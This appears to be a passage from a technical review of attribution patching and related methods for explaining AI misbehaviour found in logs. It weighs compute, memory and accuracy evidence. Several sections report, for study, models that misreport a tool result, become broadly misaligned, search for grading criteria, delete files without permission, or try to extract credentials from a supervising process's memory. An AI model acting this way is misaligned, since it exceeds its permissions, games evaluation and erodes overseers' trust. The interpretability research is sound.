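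*The Point of No Return* (2026) instead compares activations within the completions. It studies the sentence in which a model commits to a deception, and uses attribution patching to estimate what would happen if each head's activations came from an honest continuation. When the honest continuation is too short, the researchers extend it with further honest sentences. They then match the tokens by position and add up the scores across the deceptive sentence. Tokens at the same position may play different roles in the two continuations, so the sum is more meaningful than the score at any one token.

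Finding a good contrast between completions can take a lot of work, as Tan and colleagues show. For each failure, four language models proposed the first token at which the output went wrong, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. The researchers then looked for an alternative token that put the model back on a correct path when they substituted it. About 200 of 926 failures passed all the tests, with rates from 17 to 41 per cent depending on the benchmark. At the overall rate, 10,000 flagged runs would yield about 2,100 pairs, although a less strict test would keep more.

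Finally, the developer can run the same input through two versions of the model. The tokens match exactly, and the comparison suits complaints that follow an update. The versions must be closely related, because an activation vector copied into an independently trained model would be meaningless. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also expect latents that merely differ in activation between versions to be less informative after broad retraining, which changes many behaviours at once.

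Patching between versions transfers activations but leaves the receiving model's weights in place. Using actual patching, Loos and Eberle found that copying the fine-tuned model's stored keys and values was often enough to make the original model reply in German or refuse. It generally didn't transfer trained skills, such as extracting data into a structured format, which depended on the new weights. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the fine-tuned models relied less on the stored values when trained more aggressively.

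### The reference run sets the question

Each of these comparisons explains the incident relative to a reference run, so changing the reference changes the explanation. Suppose a coding agent is asked to free disk space. A tool returns a list of large folders, and the agent deletes one that contains customer data. If the reference run has the same list with that folder renamed "customer-backup", high scores point to components that respond to the name. If the reference has the same context but a completion in which the agent asks for permission, the scores relate to the choice between deleting and asking. Comparing the run with one from last month's model can reveal effects of the update.

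The three rankings could have different components at the top and all be correct. Each ranking also leaves out whatever its two runs share. If both versions of the model ignore an instruction never to delete files without permission, comparing them won't reveal why. To find out, the developer would need a reference run in which the model obeys the instruction.

### The compute bill

The number of components grows with the length of the run. Kramár and colleagues counted 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla. The agent transcripts in Tan and colleagues' study averaged 12,374 tokens, and a transcript of that length would have about 33 billion in the same model.

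A model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads has 5,120 heads in total. Patching every head at every position in a 2,000-token run takes 5,120 × 2,000 = 10.24 million forward passes for one pair of runs. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, counting the backward pass as two. The table compares the compute required, including a check of the 50 highest-ranked components in each pair.

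| Forward-pass equivalents | One pair | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, every head and position | 10.24 million | 102.4 billion |
| Attribution patching | 4 | 40,000 |
| Verification of 50 components per pair | 50 | 500,000 |

Attribution patching and verification together take 540,000 forward passes, and verification accounts for 93 per cent of them. Verification takes more passes than attribution patching once the developer checks more than four components per pair. Making attribution patching faster would therefore save very little compute, whereas verifying fewer components, or verifying them on a sample of the pairs, would save a lot.

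A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a dense model with 70 billion parameters, a pass over 2,000 tokens takes 280 trillion operations, or 0.7 seconds on a chip that sustains 400 trillion per second. The 540,000 passes would take about 105 chip-hours, which is well within a large developer's compute budget. The full activation patching sweep would take 83 chip-days for a single pair.

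Verification can take less compute than the table shows. A patch at position 1,900 of a 2,000-token run leaves the first 1,899 positions unchanged, so the developer can reuse their stored keys and values and recompute only the last 101. Layers below the patched component don't change either. Averaged over all positions and layers, a patched run then takes roughly a quarter of the compute of a full pass. The full sweep would still need the equivalent of about 2.6 million passes for one pair.

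The compute required also depends on the choice of reference. When the source value is an average the developer has already computed, each incident needs only one forward and one backward pass, or three forward-pass equivalents. Comparing two completions of the same prompt requires a forward and a backward pass for each, or six equivalents. These figures exclude the work of finding the pair, which in Tan and colleagues' procedure involved four language models and human annotators.

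### Memory for long transcripts

For a long agent transcript, memory may run out before the compute budget does, because a backward pass needs many of the intermediate values from the forward pass. Suppose the residual stream in the 80-layer example has 8,192 numbers per position, at two bytes each. Storing one vector per layer and position for a 12,374-token transcript takes about 16 gigabytes. The queries, keys, values and MLP activations inside the layers take up perhaps ten times as much.

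Gradient checkpointing, a standard training technique, stores only the input to each layer and recomputes the layer's internal activations when the backward pass reaches it. This adds about one forward pass, raising the compute for attribution patching from four forward-pass equivalents to five. Developers can also multiply gradients by activation differences one layer at a time and keep only the largest scores.

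Attention weights are a separate problem because each head has one for every pair of positions. Storing them all for this transcript would take about 20 gigabytes per layer. Modern attention code avoids storing them, but the main correction for saturated attention needs them, so the developer has to recompute them in pieces. Tan and colleagues had a similar problem when they traced influence between positions in different layers. With an 8-billion-parameter model, doubling the input from 754 to 1,508 tokens doubled the memory but more than quadrupled the time, from 3.0 to 13.3 seconds.

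Using an edited copy as the reference can greatly reduce the memory needed, because the backward pass doesn't have to reach the positions before the edit, where the two runs are identical. If the edit is at token 11,000 of 12,374, the developer can process the first 10,999 tokens with gradients off and keep only their keys and values. This avoids storing almost nine-tenths of the other activations. It doesn't work when the reference is an average over ordinary runs, because the activations then differ from the average at every position. With any reference, the developer can cut the tokens after the one the metric measures, since they can't affect the metric.

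### Has anyone done this?

No published study appears to apply attribution patching to real production traffic. Tan and colleagues describe interpretability work on realistic failures, from benchmarks or deployment, as scarce. The failures they study come from four public benchmarks and models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, and they use a different gradient-based method. Dupre la Tour and Mossing worked with completions they had sampled from models with known problems. A provider could be running such comparisons privately, but without published results, outsiders don't know how often replaying live traffic reproduces an incident, or what share of incidents can be paired with a suitable reference run.

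## Has contrastive attribution explained real misbehaviour?

In the fullest published attempt, Dupre la Tour and Mossing searched two misbehaving OpenAI models for the latents responsible. They used attribution scores to find latents that could increase or reduce the bad behaviour, but they do not report checking the scores against exact ablation. Anthropic has used a related method to explain why one of its models misreported a tool's output. Both examples come from tests the developers set up. When Anthropic analysed destructive actions in its staff's coding sessions, it relied mostly on activations and steering.

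### Ranking latents by how much they change

OpenAI's study grew out of earlier work on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as wrong medical advice, also misbehaves on unrelated topics. If a user asks how to make a quick buck, such a model might suggest selling counterfeit goods.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the misalignment by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They ran 44 prompts through the original model and nine versions, each fine-tuned on bad answers in a different field, and recorded the activations of 2.1 million sparse-autoencoder latents in a middle layer. They then ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning, which requires no gradients.

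Wang and colleagues then tested the top 1,000 latents by steering. They added a multiple of each latent's direction to the residual stream at every token while the model wrote, and a second model graded the text. A negative multiple pushes the model in the opposite direction from a positive one. They then picked the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The most powerful of the ten, called the "toxic persona" latent, responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Steering with it raised the original GPT-4o's overall misalignment score from 0 to 57 per cent. It ranked only tenth by amount of change, and the nine latents above it had less effect. The three with the next largest effects, all related to sarcasm, ranked 31st, 55th and 89th and raised the score to between 23 and 43 per cent. The other six ranked between 249th and 573rd and raised it to 15 per cent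 at most.

Activation differences worked fairly well here, because the strongest latents in the final ten were all in the top 100. But the ranking can't show which of those 100 matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeats the comparison on four other models. Judging by their explanations, most of the latents that shifted most had no apparent connection to alignment. Many responded to particular tokens, prompt structure or conversation format. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses the change in activation only as the first stage of a three-stage search to separate latents that cause misalignment from those that merely accompany it.

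### Two completions of the same prompt

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution to choose which latents to steer with. They first studied a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and that had become misaligned more broadly. They repeatedly sampled its responses to prompts that it sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and collected 35 pairs, each with one misaligned and one aligned completion of the same prompt. They collected 148 pairs for the second case, a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

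They scored every latent on each completion, averaged the scores over the tokens of the prompt, and subtracted the aligned completion's average from the misaligned one's. For a prompt of T tokens, the result for latent i is:

score(i) = (1/T) Σₜ −[(gₜ − g′ₜ) · dᵢ] × [(aₜ − ā) · dᵢ]

Here gₜ and g′ₜ are the gradients of the log-loss for the misaligned and aligned completions, dᵢ is the latent's direction, and aₜ − ā is the activation minus its average. They averaged this score over all pairs and kept the 100 latents with the highest averages.

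The second bracket is the same for both completions, so the contrast comes only from the gradients. Suppose a latent is 2.0 above its average at some token, and raising it slightly lowers the misaligned completion's loss by 0.3 per unit and raises the aligned completion's loss by 0.1 per unit. The score at that token is (0.3 + 0.1) × 2.0 = 0.8. By this estimate, resetting the latent to its average there would cut the odds of the misaligned completion against the aligned one to about 45 per cent (e^−0.8) of their previous value.

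The formula misses some possible causes. It only covers prompt tokens, so it doesn't count the effect of a latent that becomes active after the model has begun a bad answer and helps continue it. It could also miss a latent whose activation fine-tuning has raised on every prompt. If the researchers calculate ā with the fine-tuned model, such a latent is always close to its average and scores near zero. Calculating ā with the original model would avoid this problem.

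Many of the highest-scoring latents in the first case looked relevant. The vocabulary tokens closest to their directions included "outrage" for the top latent, "murdering" for the second and "fraudulent" for the fourth. Such words are weak evidence of what a latent does, so the researchers tested all 100 by steering. They pushed the misaligned model away from each latent and a separate, well-behaved model towards it, and GPT-5 graded the completions. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models.

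In both cases, the attribution list contained more latents that increased or decreased the behaviour, and the average change was larger. The researchers also plotted the typical range of effects from steering with random latents, since strong steering in any direction can change what a model writes.

The same latent had the highest attribution score in both cases. Steering with it also increased both behaviours more than steering with any other latent on either list, raising misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. The first figure must be in percentage points, because the model showed no misaligned behaviour before steering. This latent is most active on heated political argument, and steering with it makes the model write in an aggressive, incendiary style. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature and say the overlap deserves more study.

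The two kinds of misbehaviour may share a cause. Or the latent may control how extreme the model's language is, and text that is extreme enough may fail both grading rubrics. The latent ranked first before anyone steered with it, which is evidence against the result being purely an artefact of steering, but a latent that controls tone could also have a large gradient for both kinds of bad completion. Telling these explanations apart would require completions that are misaligned in content but calm in tone.

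### What steering confirms

Steering tests whether pushing the model along a latent's direction can change its behaviour. The attribution score estimates only how much less likely this completion would have been if the latent had stayed at its average on the prompt. Steering affects every token, including those the model writes, and the experimenter chooses the size of the push. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), which continues the work on GPT-4o, the push is 0.4 times the typical size of the whole residual stream. This may be much larger than anything the latent contributed in a normal run. If such a push makes a healthy model misbehave, the latent can cause misbehaviour, but it may not have caused it in the logged run.

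Steering a faulty model back to good behaviour is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI tested latents whose activation had fallen after fine-tuning. Adding back the one that had fallen most, which OpenAI links to the assistant's default persona, brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every faulty model, with almost no incoherent text. Yet subtracting many of the latents that best repaired these models did little to make the original model misbehave. OpenAI concludes that these latents protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona latent and its relatives cause it. A reviewer who knew only that steering with a latent had fixed the model couldn't tell whether that latent protected against misalignment or caused it.

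A strong push can have the opposite effect from a weak one. Anthropic found examples of this in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. In one session, a user asked an earlier version of the model to fix a bug and push a signed commit, but the signing credentials were missing. The model searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a supervising process. Pushing it away from a feature (what this report calls a latent) for "unsafe and risky code" made it do the task by ordinary means. Pushing it towards the feature also suppressed the search, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused.

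In other settings, moderate steering towards such a feature increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering reduced it. Anthropic suggests that the features represent both the forbidden action and its wrongness, and that the wrongness has the stronger effect at high steering strength. A gradient only describes the effect of a small change to the logged activation, so it could correctly indicate that a latent encouraged the behaviour even if strong steering with that latent prevents it, and the steering test would then wrongly reject the score.

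A direct check would be to reset a latent on the prompt tokens to its average and measure the change in each completion's log-loss, which is what the score estimates. With all the prompt tokens reset together, checking the top 100 latents would take 7,000 forward passes for the 70 completions in the first case and 29,600 for the second case. Dupre la Tour and Mossing report no such test, even for the top 100. Their results therefore show that the scores are useful for finding latents to steer with, but not how accurate the estimates are.

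### Was the comparison fair?

The activation-difference list of latents comes from comparing two models, while the attribution list comes from comparing good and bad completions from a single model. Only the attribution method used examples already sorted by the behaviour under investigation. Some or all of its advantage may come from these better examples, and the study doesn't separate their effect from that of the gradient.

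The researchers could have tested this by choosing latents by their activation differences on the same pairs. These differences are zero on the prompt, but not on the completion tokens. If those latents had steered the model just as well, the success would be due to the sorted pairs. If they had steered it less well, that would be better evidence for using gradients.

The steering test also favours attribution because half of the attribution score is a gradient along the latent's direction. That gradient measures how a small push would change the completion's probability, and steering is a large push in the same direction. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend ranking by the gradient alone when the aim is to steer, and that ranking might have beaten both lists. Ablation would test more directly which latents contributed to the completion.

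The result is still useful in practice. Attribution found more effective latents using only one model, so a developer can use it when there is no well-behaved related model to compare against.

It is less clear how far this carries over to an incident review. OpenAI knew what was wrong with both models and could sample the behaviour until it had enough pairs. A reviewer with a one-off incident may never get a second example, let alone 35 pairs. The study also covers only one middle layer, so it can't show which attention heads wrote the information there. Its scores leave out the autoencoder's encoder. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that the estimate is poor when the gradient comes from the flat part of a curve, but they use it without the available corrections.

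### A false report about a tool

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 contains the clearest case of a laboratory changing its diagnosis because of attribution. Automated tests had found that the model sometimes misreported tool results. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active in the transcript, so the investigators suspected the model was trying to deceive the user.

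They then computed an attribution graph, which maps how the active features in a run contribute to one another and to the output. To build one, researchers replace parts of the model with an auxiliary network made of more interpretable features. They hold the attention weights and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps at their values from the run. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of earlier contributions, so a backward pass can calculate each contribution exactly. The result is exact only for the simplified network, which may differ from the real model.

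The graph showed two mechanisms influencing the number. One used the tool's output and promoted an ending of 92. The other, which was stronger, promoted 91 and used the user's description of the problem, where the model had already worked out the answer before calling the tool. Anthropic concluded that the model wrote 491 because it had attended to its own earlier calculation, not because it intended to deceive.

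The deception features became active on the tokens after 491, so they can't have caused the model to write that number. They still seem to reflect something real. Anthropic also applied an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words, to the token after "491", and it described an assistant about to complete a deceptive response. When the researchers let the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote lines such as "hmm, are you sure?". Anthropic interprets this as the model recognising the discrepancy once it had made the false report.

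A reviewer who relied on active features alone would have had good reason to conclude that the model was deceiving the user. Attribution gave a more specific and more benign explanation, but only of why the model wrote 491 rather than 492. It does not explain why the model presented 491 as the tool's result instead of adding that the tool disagreed. Explaining that would require a contrast with a completion that admits the discrepancy. Anthropic also reports no experiment that suppressed the earlier calculation to test whether the model would then report 492.

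Another limitation is that a standard attribution graph holds attention fixed, so it shows which positions supplied the information but not why the heads attended to them. In this example, it can show that the model gave the earlier answer more weight than the tool's output, but not why. Attribution patching doesn't have this limitation, because its gradients also pass through the queries and keys. However, this means saturated attention can cause errors in its estimates.

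### Transcripts from training and internal use

Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview comes closer to reviewing logs at scale. The company sampled transcripts from the model's training and monitored features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude-based system grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those with uninteresting explanations, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most concerning groups.

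In one transcript found by this method, the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. The method needs one forward pass per transcript and no reference run, so it takes less compute than attribution patching. It can find incidents, but an active feature doesn't explain why the model acted as it did.

Anthropic also investigated destructive actions in its staff's sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete and overwriting another developer's work. The researchers cut the transcripts off just before the destructive action and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue them many times. They then steered the model with a set of features and with directions that represent emotions or personality traits. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made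 the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia or traits such as "cautious" had the opposite effect.

The researchers then compared activations shortly before destructive actions with those before the model stopped to think in otherwise similar transcripts. This resembles comparing incident runs with reference runs. The positive emotions were more active before the destructive actions, and the negative emotions and careful traits were less active. This matches the steering results, which makes a causal role more plausible. But the researchers could only find effects among the candidates they had chosen to test. Attribution could have ranked every feature in the autoencoder and might have found one they hadn't thought to include.

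Anthropic says it used gradient attributions "in some cases" to find causally important features, but for the sessions described here it presents only activations, written descriptions of them, and steering as evidence. Attribution might have helped explain the search for credentials. Features for security risks were active during the search, alongside others for persisting after failure and trying a fallback method. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. Contrastive attribution would estimate how much each of these features contributed to the decision by comparing the next step of the search with a completion in which the model reports the missing credentials and stops.

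In its summary of the tests on Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic writes that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some reckless actions are transgressive while it performs them. Active features can support a claim about what the model represents, but a claim that this awareness encouraged or restrained the action needs evidence of an effect on the output.

### Long conversations and ordinary failures

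Troubling behaviour can develop over many turns, and a graph with separate features for every token quickly becomes unreadable. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder that represents each turn of a conversation as a whole. The researchers applied it to a 14-turn conversation in which a model went from refusing requests to producing repetitive nonsense. They traced the strongest connections backwards from the nonsense by hand. The path ran from features for AI safety, nuclear weapons and domination in earlier turns, through a feature that detects adversarial prompts, to the nonsense.

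When the researchers repeated this with token-level features combined by turn, the path led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". They consider this incoherent and prefer the first graph. They may be right, but a coherent explanation can still be wrong, particularly when people choose which connections to follow. The repetitive text could have a mundane cause, such as a formatting feature that stays active too long. It would be more convincing to suppress the adversarial-prompt feature and check whether the nonsense stopped.

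*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tests how well gradients identify the user turns that contributed to an unsafe reply, using 146 adversarial conversations and two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B. One method multiplies each input token's embedding by the gradient of the average log-likelihood of the first unsafe reply. This amounts to attribution patching on the input instead of internal components, with a source value of zero. A probe that the researchers trained for the task ranked the right turn first more often than this method did, by 11.9 percentage points.

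A purpose-trained probe should have an advantage over a general method, so this isn't a strong argument against gradients. The test also scored the unsafe reply without contrasting it with a safe one, so the score covers everything that made the unsafe reply likely, including its topic and grammar. Subtracting the score for a safe reply would remove much of what the two have in common. More surprisingly, the simple gradient method ranked turns better than integrated gradients, a correction that averages gradients over many intermediate inputs (32 in this test). The extra computation therefore doesn't guarantee a better ranking, at least when the source value is zero.

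Tan and colleagues used a contrast to study ordinary benchmark failures. They traced the difference between the logits of the wrong token and its alternative to the input and to hidden states in each layer, using relevance propagation, which is related to the gradient method. Even among the failures with a clean contrast, the method gave informative signals for only some, and Tan and colleagues describe it as "not universally applicable".

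## How closely do the estimates match real patching?

Dupre la Tour and Mossing didn't check their scores against exact ablation. Other researchers have run that kind of check on smaller models, mostly with single-sentence prompts. Their results look contradictory because "accurate" can mean three things: the estimates give the right size for each effect, they rank the components correctly even when the sizes are wrong, or the highest-scoring components reproduce the behaviour when an experimenter keeps only those and patches everything else.

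The estimates can rank components in the right order even if every estimate is double the true effect. Even exact effect sizes don't guarantee that the chosen components together reproduce the behavior. When either of two heads can trigger a refusal alone, both rank at the bottom under exact patching in the incident run, but a circuit that leaves out both wouldn't refuse.

### The size of each effect

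In an early check in 2023, Syed and colleagues plotted the estimated effect of each edge against its true effect in a small transformer that completes the descriptions programmers write inside Python functions. A straight line through the estimates accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The line's slope was 0.531, which they took as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

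The slope of 0.531 is weak evidence that the estimates are too large. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the estimates and the true effects had almost the same spread, and the line is shallow because the points are scattered. With the axes swapped, the slope would be about 0.51, and the same reasoning would suggest that the estimates are half as large as they should be.

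The evidence of overestimation is better for a few outliers. Syed and colleagues took the edge with the highest estimate and moved its activation gradually from the base value to the source value. The metric rose quickly and then flattened, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the effect. The other outliers behaved the same way.

Yet these loose estimates matched hand-mapped circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Inaccurate estimates can still pick the right edges because selection depends only on whether each estimate passes a cut-off. An edge with a true effect of 1 stays in the circuit whether its estimate is 0.5 or 3, although errors of that size sharply lower the R². In GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bag, only six edges outside the known circuit scored beyond ±0.25. The circuit test also compared the edges with hand-mapped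 circuits, not with activation patching, so a method could do well on it without matching activation patching closely.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used the name sentences, a set of factual completions, and a "greater-than" task in which the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. Their metric was the log-probability of the correct next token.

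The error is the average gap between the estimated and true effects of the five attention heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of the true effects. If the true effects run from −1 to +4, a range of 5, and the average gap is 1, the error is 20 per cent. A gap of 1 is tolerable for a head whose true effect is 4, but for the fifth head, with a true effect of perhaps 1.2, it is nearly as large as the effect itself. The percentages therefore understate how large the errors are relative to the smaller effects among the five.

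| Top-five error of plain attribution patching (%) | Name sentences | Greater-than | Factual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.1 | 44.1 | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 35.7 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | – | 41.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 7.4 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 19.5 | 53.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8 |

The error depends far more on the task than on the size of the model. It is between 15 and 22 per cent on the name task in every model, and between 42 and 69 per cent on factual completion. One likely reason is that the name task swaps one name for another, while the factual completion and greater-than tasks replace a token with a random one from the vocabulary, which is a less natural change. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's errors on the name and greater-than tasks are almost equal.

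The lowest figure, 7.4 per cent, may be a mistake. Zhang and Wang leave out several other methods for Gemma-2-2B on the greater-than task because its tokeniser splits two-digit numbers, but that problem seems to apply to this method too. They also report 7.4 per cent as Gemma-2-2B's median error in a different experiment. Without the 7.4 per cent figure, the range starts at 14.8 per cent.

The estimates are closer to real patching for most heads than for the top five. In Zhang and Wang's broader sweeps, the median relative error for attention heads was between 4 and 7 per cent in four models. This median isn't directly comparable with the measure for the top five, but the difference suggests that attribution patching is least precise for the heads a reviewer most wants to know about.

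The error also varies with the type of component:

- For MLP neurons, the median was 33 to 35 per cent when Zhang and Wang took the gradient before the activation function f, and 4 to 6 per cent when they took it after. Patching either value has the same true effect, so it makes sense to score neurons after f, as Kramár and colleagues did.
- For the whole residual stream, it was 42 to 45 per cent, in line with Nanda's warning about large components.
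- For whole MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 46 per cent. Nanda had found good estimates for all but the first MLP in GPT-2 Small, so that result doesn't carry over to every model.

The estimates were most accurate for sparse-autoencoder latents. At two layers of GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang compared estimates for about 2,500 latents per layer with exact patching on the name sentences, and the correlation was at least 0.9996. A linear estimate suits a single latent because it is a small part of the residual stream. This result is encouraging for work like OpenAI's, but it comes from one small model and one simple task, and a few latents with large effects can dominate a correlation.

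### The order of the list

A reviewer who plans to verify the top components can live with wrong sizes if the order is right. Zhang and Wang measured the order with Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of heads:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Zhang and Wang's values ran from 0.35, for Pythia-410M on the name sentences, to 0.72, for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion. If there are no ties, the estimates put between 68 and 86 per cent of pairs in the right order. Zhang and Wang call this ranking "already strong", which is generous at the lower end, but many heads have almost no effect, so their order doesn't matter.

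The setting with the highest τ has a top-five error of 52 per cent, so a ranking can be good overall when the sizes are poor. Zhang and Wang calculated τ after averaging each head's scores over all the prompts, which can improve agreement considerably. When they compared the top five by estimate with the true top five on individual prompts in the same setting, the lists for Gemma-2-2B shared only 47 per cent of their heads on average. For factual completion in three models, the overlap was between 31 and 47 per cent, against 78 to 88 per cent for the name sentences. Someone investigating a one-off incident has only one prompt pair, so the lower figures are a better guide to what they can expect.

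In GPT-2 Small, the 20 heads with the largest estimated effects on the name sentences included 19 of the true top 20. The one missing was head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11), which detects repeated names. Its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but its estimated effect was only 0.174, which ranked 27th.

Zhang and Wang say that rank 27 puts the head outside any reasonable circuit. That may be too pessimistic for an incident review, because a reviewer who verified the top 50 heads would have found it. In a long run with millions of combinations of head and position, though, a similar underestimate could lower a component's rank by thousands of places.

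Kramár and colleagues designed their accuracy measure around this problem. They rank components by estimated effect, patch them one at a time from the top, and count the forward passes needed to find all K components with the largest true effects. The count includes the passes used to make the estimates. With a perfect ranking, verification would take K passes. In the L4H11 example, finding the true top seven would take at least 27 passes, because the reviewer would have to patch every component ranked above L4H11 first.

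This measure penalises false negatives heavily, but each false positive adds only the pass needed to reject it. It suits a review that will verify its results anyway. A single summary figure averages the compute needed over values of K on a logarithmic scale, with weight 1/K, so finding the top 10 counts about as much as finding the next several dozen.

Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The components were either individual neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, each at a separate token position. They compared attribution patching with exact patching in random order, and with methods that patch many components together and then narrow down the search. Attribution patching found the important components with much less computation than any of these. But it ranked some components with large effects very low, especially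 queries and keys. Saturated attention explains many of those cases.

Kramár and colleagues mostly used closely matched prompts, such as a pair that asked for the country of Barcelona in one run and of Beijing in the other. The exception was the pair of unrelated snippets, which is the most like an unmatched production log. The method did only somewhat worse on it, but this was a single pair, and they chose it because their smallest model predicted the next word well in both snippets. They call the evidence tentative.

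Zhang and Wang also took source activations from different prompts and measured the error across attention heads. In five tests on small models, the median error was between 5 and 17 per cent. One of these tests, on Gemma-2-2B, gave 16 per cent, compared with 7 per cent when they replaced only one token. Poorly matched runs seem to make the estimates less accurate but still useful.

### Do the chosen components work together?

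Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a standard test for this, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. A method scores every edge in a model, and the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring edges as a circuit. It patches all the other edges with values from a second prompt and measures how much of the original behaviour survives. If m is the logit difference, the faithfulness of the circuit is:

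f = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything patched) / (m in the full model − m with everything patched)

In the translation example, the lean towards refusal is +4 in the incident run and −6 with everything patched. If the circuit alone gives +2, its faithfulness is 8/10, or 0.8. The benchmark repeats this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and produces two scores. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and rewards finding the edges that help the model reach the right answer. The circuit-model distance is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best. It also penalises circuits that exceed the full model's performance, for instance because they leave out edges that work against the answer. The distance is more relevant to an incident review, which should also find the components that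 pushed against the behaviour.

Mueller and colleagues tested edge attribution patching and a variant that uses integrated gradients with five steps. Both did far better than random scores, whose distance was about 0.7. The plain method's distance ranged from 0.01 to 0.18 across eleven combinations of model and task. To two decimal places, the variant had the smaller distance in four combinations, the plain method had the smaller distance in three, and they tied in four. Mueller and colleagues rank the variant first on average across both measures, but its advantage on distance is small.

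Zhang and Wang reran both methods in 2026 on six combinations, leaving out the largest model. The integrated-gradients variant had the better performance ratio in all six, sometimes by a wide margin, but each method had the smaller distance in three. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on the name sentences, they measured a distance of 0.04 for the plain method, compared with the 0.15 that Mueller and colleagues had measured. That gap is larger than most of the differences between the two methods, so a small difference on this benchmark is weak evidence that one method is better.

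Plain attribution patching is now mainly a baseline on the benchmark. Zhang and Wang's corrected scores beat both methods on both measures in five of the six combinations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition using the benchmark did particularly well by combining several methods and by removing components whose contributions were unstable.

The benchmark is a poor test of whether the estimates match activation patching, because exact patching sometimes scores worse than they do. For Qwen on the name sentences, choosing edges by their exact effects gave a distance of 0.49, against 0.15 for the estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of changing many edges together. The estimates also treat each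 edge separately, so their better result probably comes from using more examples, or from errors that happened to help, rather than from greater accuracy about individual edges.

Two features of the benchmark also limit its usefulness to a reviewer. First, it measures circuit size on a linear scale, so circuits with more than 20 per cent of the edges account for 80 per cent of the area, whereas a reviewer is more likely to look at a few dozen components. Second, the good results are for edges. When Mueller and colleagues scored whole components instead, plain attribution patching had distances between 0.28 and 0.69. This is partly because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing edges when a circuit includes that component, which makes such circuits large.

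### Would another sample give the same circuit?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied how much the scores and circuits change with the data and the settings. They calculated exact effects for the edges of GPT-2 Small on individual prompt pairs. Across pairs, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half the mean. For the attribution patching estimates, it was often larger than the mean.

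When an edge's actual effect is large in one run and small in the next, that difference is useful to a reviewer investigating an incident in the first run. The extra variation in the estimates, however, makes a score from a single pair less trustworthy. The estimates were also generally smaller than the exact effects, whereas Syed and colleagues concluded from their slope that the estimates were larger, so a reviewer can't correct them by a fixed factor.

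Méloux and colleagues then resampled the original dataset 100 times, with replacement, and built a circuit from each sample using integrated gradients. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 20 edges with that score would share about 14. Generating fresh datasets raised the average to 0.79, and rewording the prompts gave 0.80. The resampled datasets may have done worse because drawing with replacement repeats some examples and leaves out about 37 per cent of the originals, so each dataset contains less information.

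The settings mattered even more. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of gradient method, averaging method and replacement value. Six of the resulting circuits had nearly the same error, disagreeing with the full model on 19 or 20 per cent of prompts. Yet two of those six shared less than a tenth of their edges with the most typical circuit in the group. A reviewer who saw only one of the six could not tell that a very different list of edges did about as well.

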